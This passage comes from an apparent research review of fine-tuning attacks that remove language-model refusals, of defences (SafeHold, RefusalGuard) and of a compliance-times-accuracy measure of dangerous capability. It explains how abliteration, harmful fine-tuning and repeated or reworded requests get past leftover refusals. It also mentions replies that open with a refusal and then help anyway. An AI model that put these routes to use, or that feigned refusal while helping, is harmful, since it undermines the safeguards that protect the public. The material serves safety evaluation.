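| Predictions for the first token | 72% |
| Predictions for the first token, plus the first token of the refusal | 62% |
| The whole refusal | 43% |
| Predictions for the first token, plus the whole refusal (SafeHold) | 23% |

The original models answered 52% of these requests, so SafeHold made them safer than they had been before the harmful training. It probably adds refusals as well as preserving existing ones, since it teaches the model to refuse at every step. The defended models also solved more of a standard set of harmless programming problems than models fine-tuned without protection (48% versus 38%).

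The 23% average covers a wide range, from 10% for a small Llama model to 39% for a Mistral model. SafeHold's results also depend on how strongly it trains the refusal. For a DeepSeek model, halving that strength raised the share of harmful requests answered from 35% to 70%, and doubling it raised the share to 59%. A company would have to find a good setting for each model without knowing what its customers will submit. Without protection, the fine-tuned models complied with nearly all harmful requests but refused 59% of harmless ones that merely sounded harmful, an odd result that needs checking.

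*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) applies the idea of concept cones from Wollschläger and colleagues. The method identifies a small group of refusal directions in the original model and penalises fine-tuning for moving internal states along them, while leaving other directions free for the new task. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned five models with roughly 2 to 14 billion parameters on ten harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and test set. With RefusalGuard, they succeeded at most 3% of the time, except for one result of 6.7%.

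This protection lowered the models' scores on a test of school mathematics by about 9 to 10 percentage points. The drop in performance was smaller when the training data were harmless. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on medical questions, attacks succeeded 33% to 38% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 4% to 5% with RefusalGuard, which lowered accuracy on the medical task by only 1.7 points.

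However, ten harmful examples make a weak attack, and layer freezing also worked against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. The paper's safety results are also hard to reconcile. After the ten-example attack, RefusalGuard models refused 93% to 99% of harmful requests, yet 12% to 36% of their replies were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness. Some replies may have begun with a refusal and then helped anyway, as in Tian and colleagues' experiment. If so, the low attack success rates understate how often the defence failed.

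Neither method protects published weights, because someone who has downloaded a model can simply use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

### Separating refusal from capability

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much help a model can give. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two measurements:

effective capability = compliance × accuracy

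Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects that it answers correctly. To keep refusals from affecting accuracy, the toolkit uses the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have refused. The safety gap is the difference in effective capability between the original model and a version without its safeguards.

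The researchers removed safeguards from Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters by fine-tuning all of them and abliterating all but the largest. Accuracy on biology ranged from about 55% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance typically rose from under 5% to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, effective capability (compliance multiplied by accuracy) would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest.

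Most of the unmodified models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a developer who tested only those would not see that larger models become more dangerous once someone removes their refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public reports from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025 and found no sign that these companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

Leftover refusals reduce effective capability only a little, much less than lack of knowledge does. If the largest model still refused 20% of dangerous requests, its effective capability would be 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. A model that complied with every request but had to guess among four answers would score 1.00 × 0.25 = 0.25. Even 0.25 is too high, because lucky guesses on a quiz would not help someone make a weapon.

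The measure is only a rough proxy. A model may be worse at open-ended dangerous tasks than at multiple-choice questions, and the product would then overstate the danger. The measure also leaves out the quality of written answers, which fine-tuning typically lowered by 10 to 30 points on harmless trivia questions, with smaller losses in larger models. Abliteration hardly affected the quality of these answers.

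### What happens when a user asks again

The 0.68 figure also assumes that the user asks only once. If a decensored model refuses each attempt independently with a probability of 20%, the probability that it refuses n times in a row is 0.2ⁿ. A user who asks three times therefore has a 0.8% chance of getting no answer.

Repeating requests also helps with projects that need several answers. If a user needs answers to five different requests and makes each one once, the chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With up to three attempts at each, the chance rises to 0.992⁵, or about 96%.

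The attempts may not be independent, however. A refusal rate of 20% could mean that the model refuses every request a fifth of the time, or that it always refuses a fifth of requests and never refuses the rest. It could also be a mixture, in which the model always refuses 10% of requests and refuses each of the others one time in nine. All three models would have the same refusal rate in a test that asks each question once:

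| Attempts | Every request refused 20% of the time | Mixture | A fifth of requests always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

Real models probably come closer to the mixture. The abliterated GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, refused 62% of requests about violence and 15% of those about illegal goods. Even if attempts were independent within each subject, three in a row would all fail 24% of the time for violence (0.62³) and 0.3% of the time for illegal goods (0.15³). A model that always chooses the most likely token normally gives the same reply to the same prompt, so repeating a request word for word would not help.

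Users can also reword a request that the model always refuses, and the new wording may succeed. To measure how much protection leftover refusals give, researchers would need to make each request many times and in several wordings, then report how many requests the model never answers. A company that hosts a model can notice repeated attempts and suspend the account, but nobody can do that when the model runs on the user's own computer.

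Asking again doesn't help if the model never learned the answer. It may give a different wrong answer each time, and a user who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell which, if any, is right.
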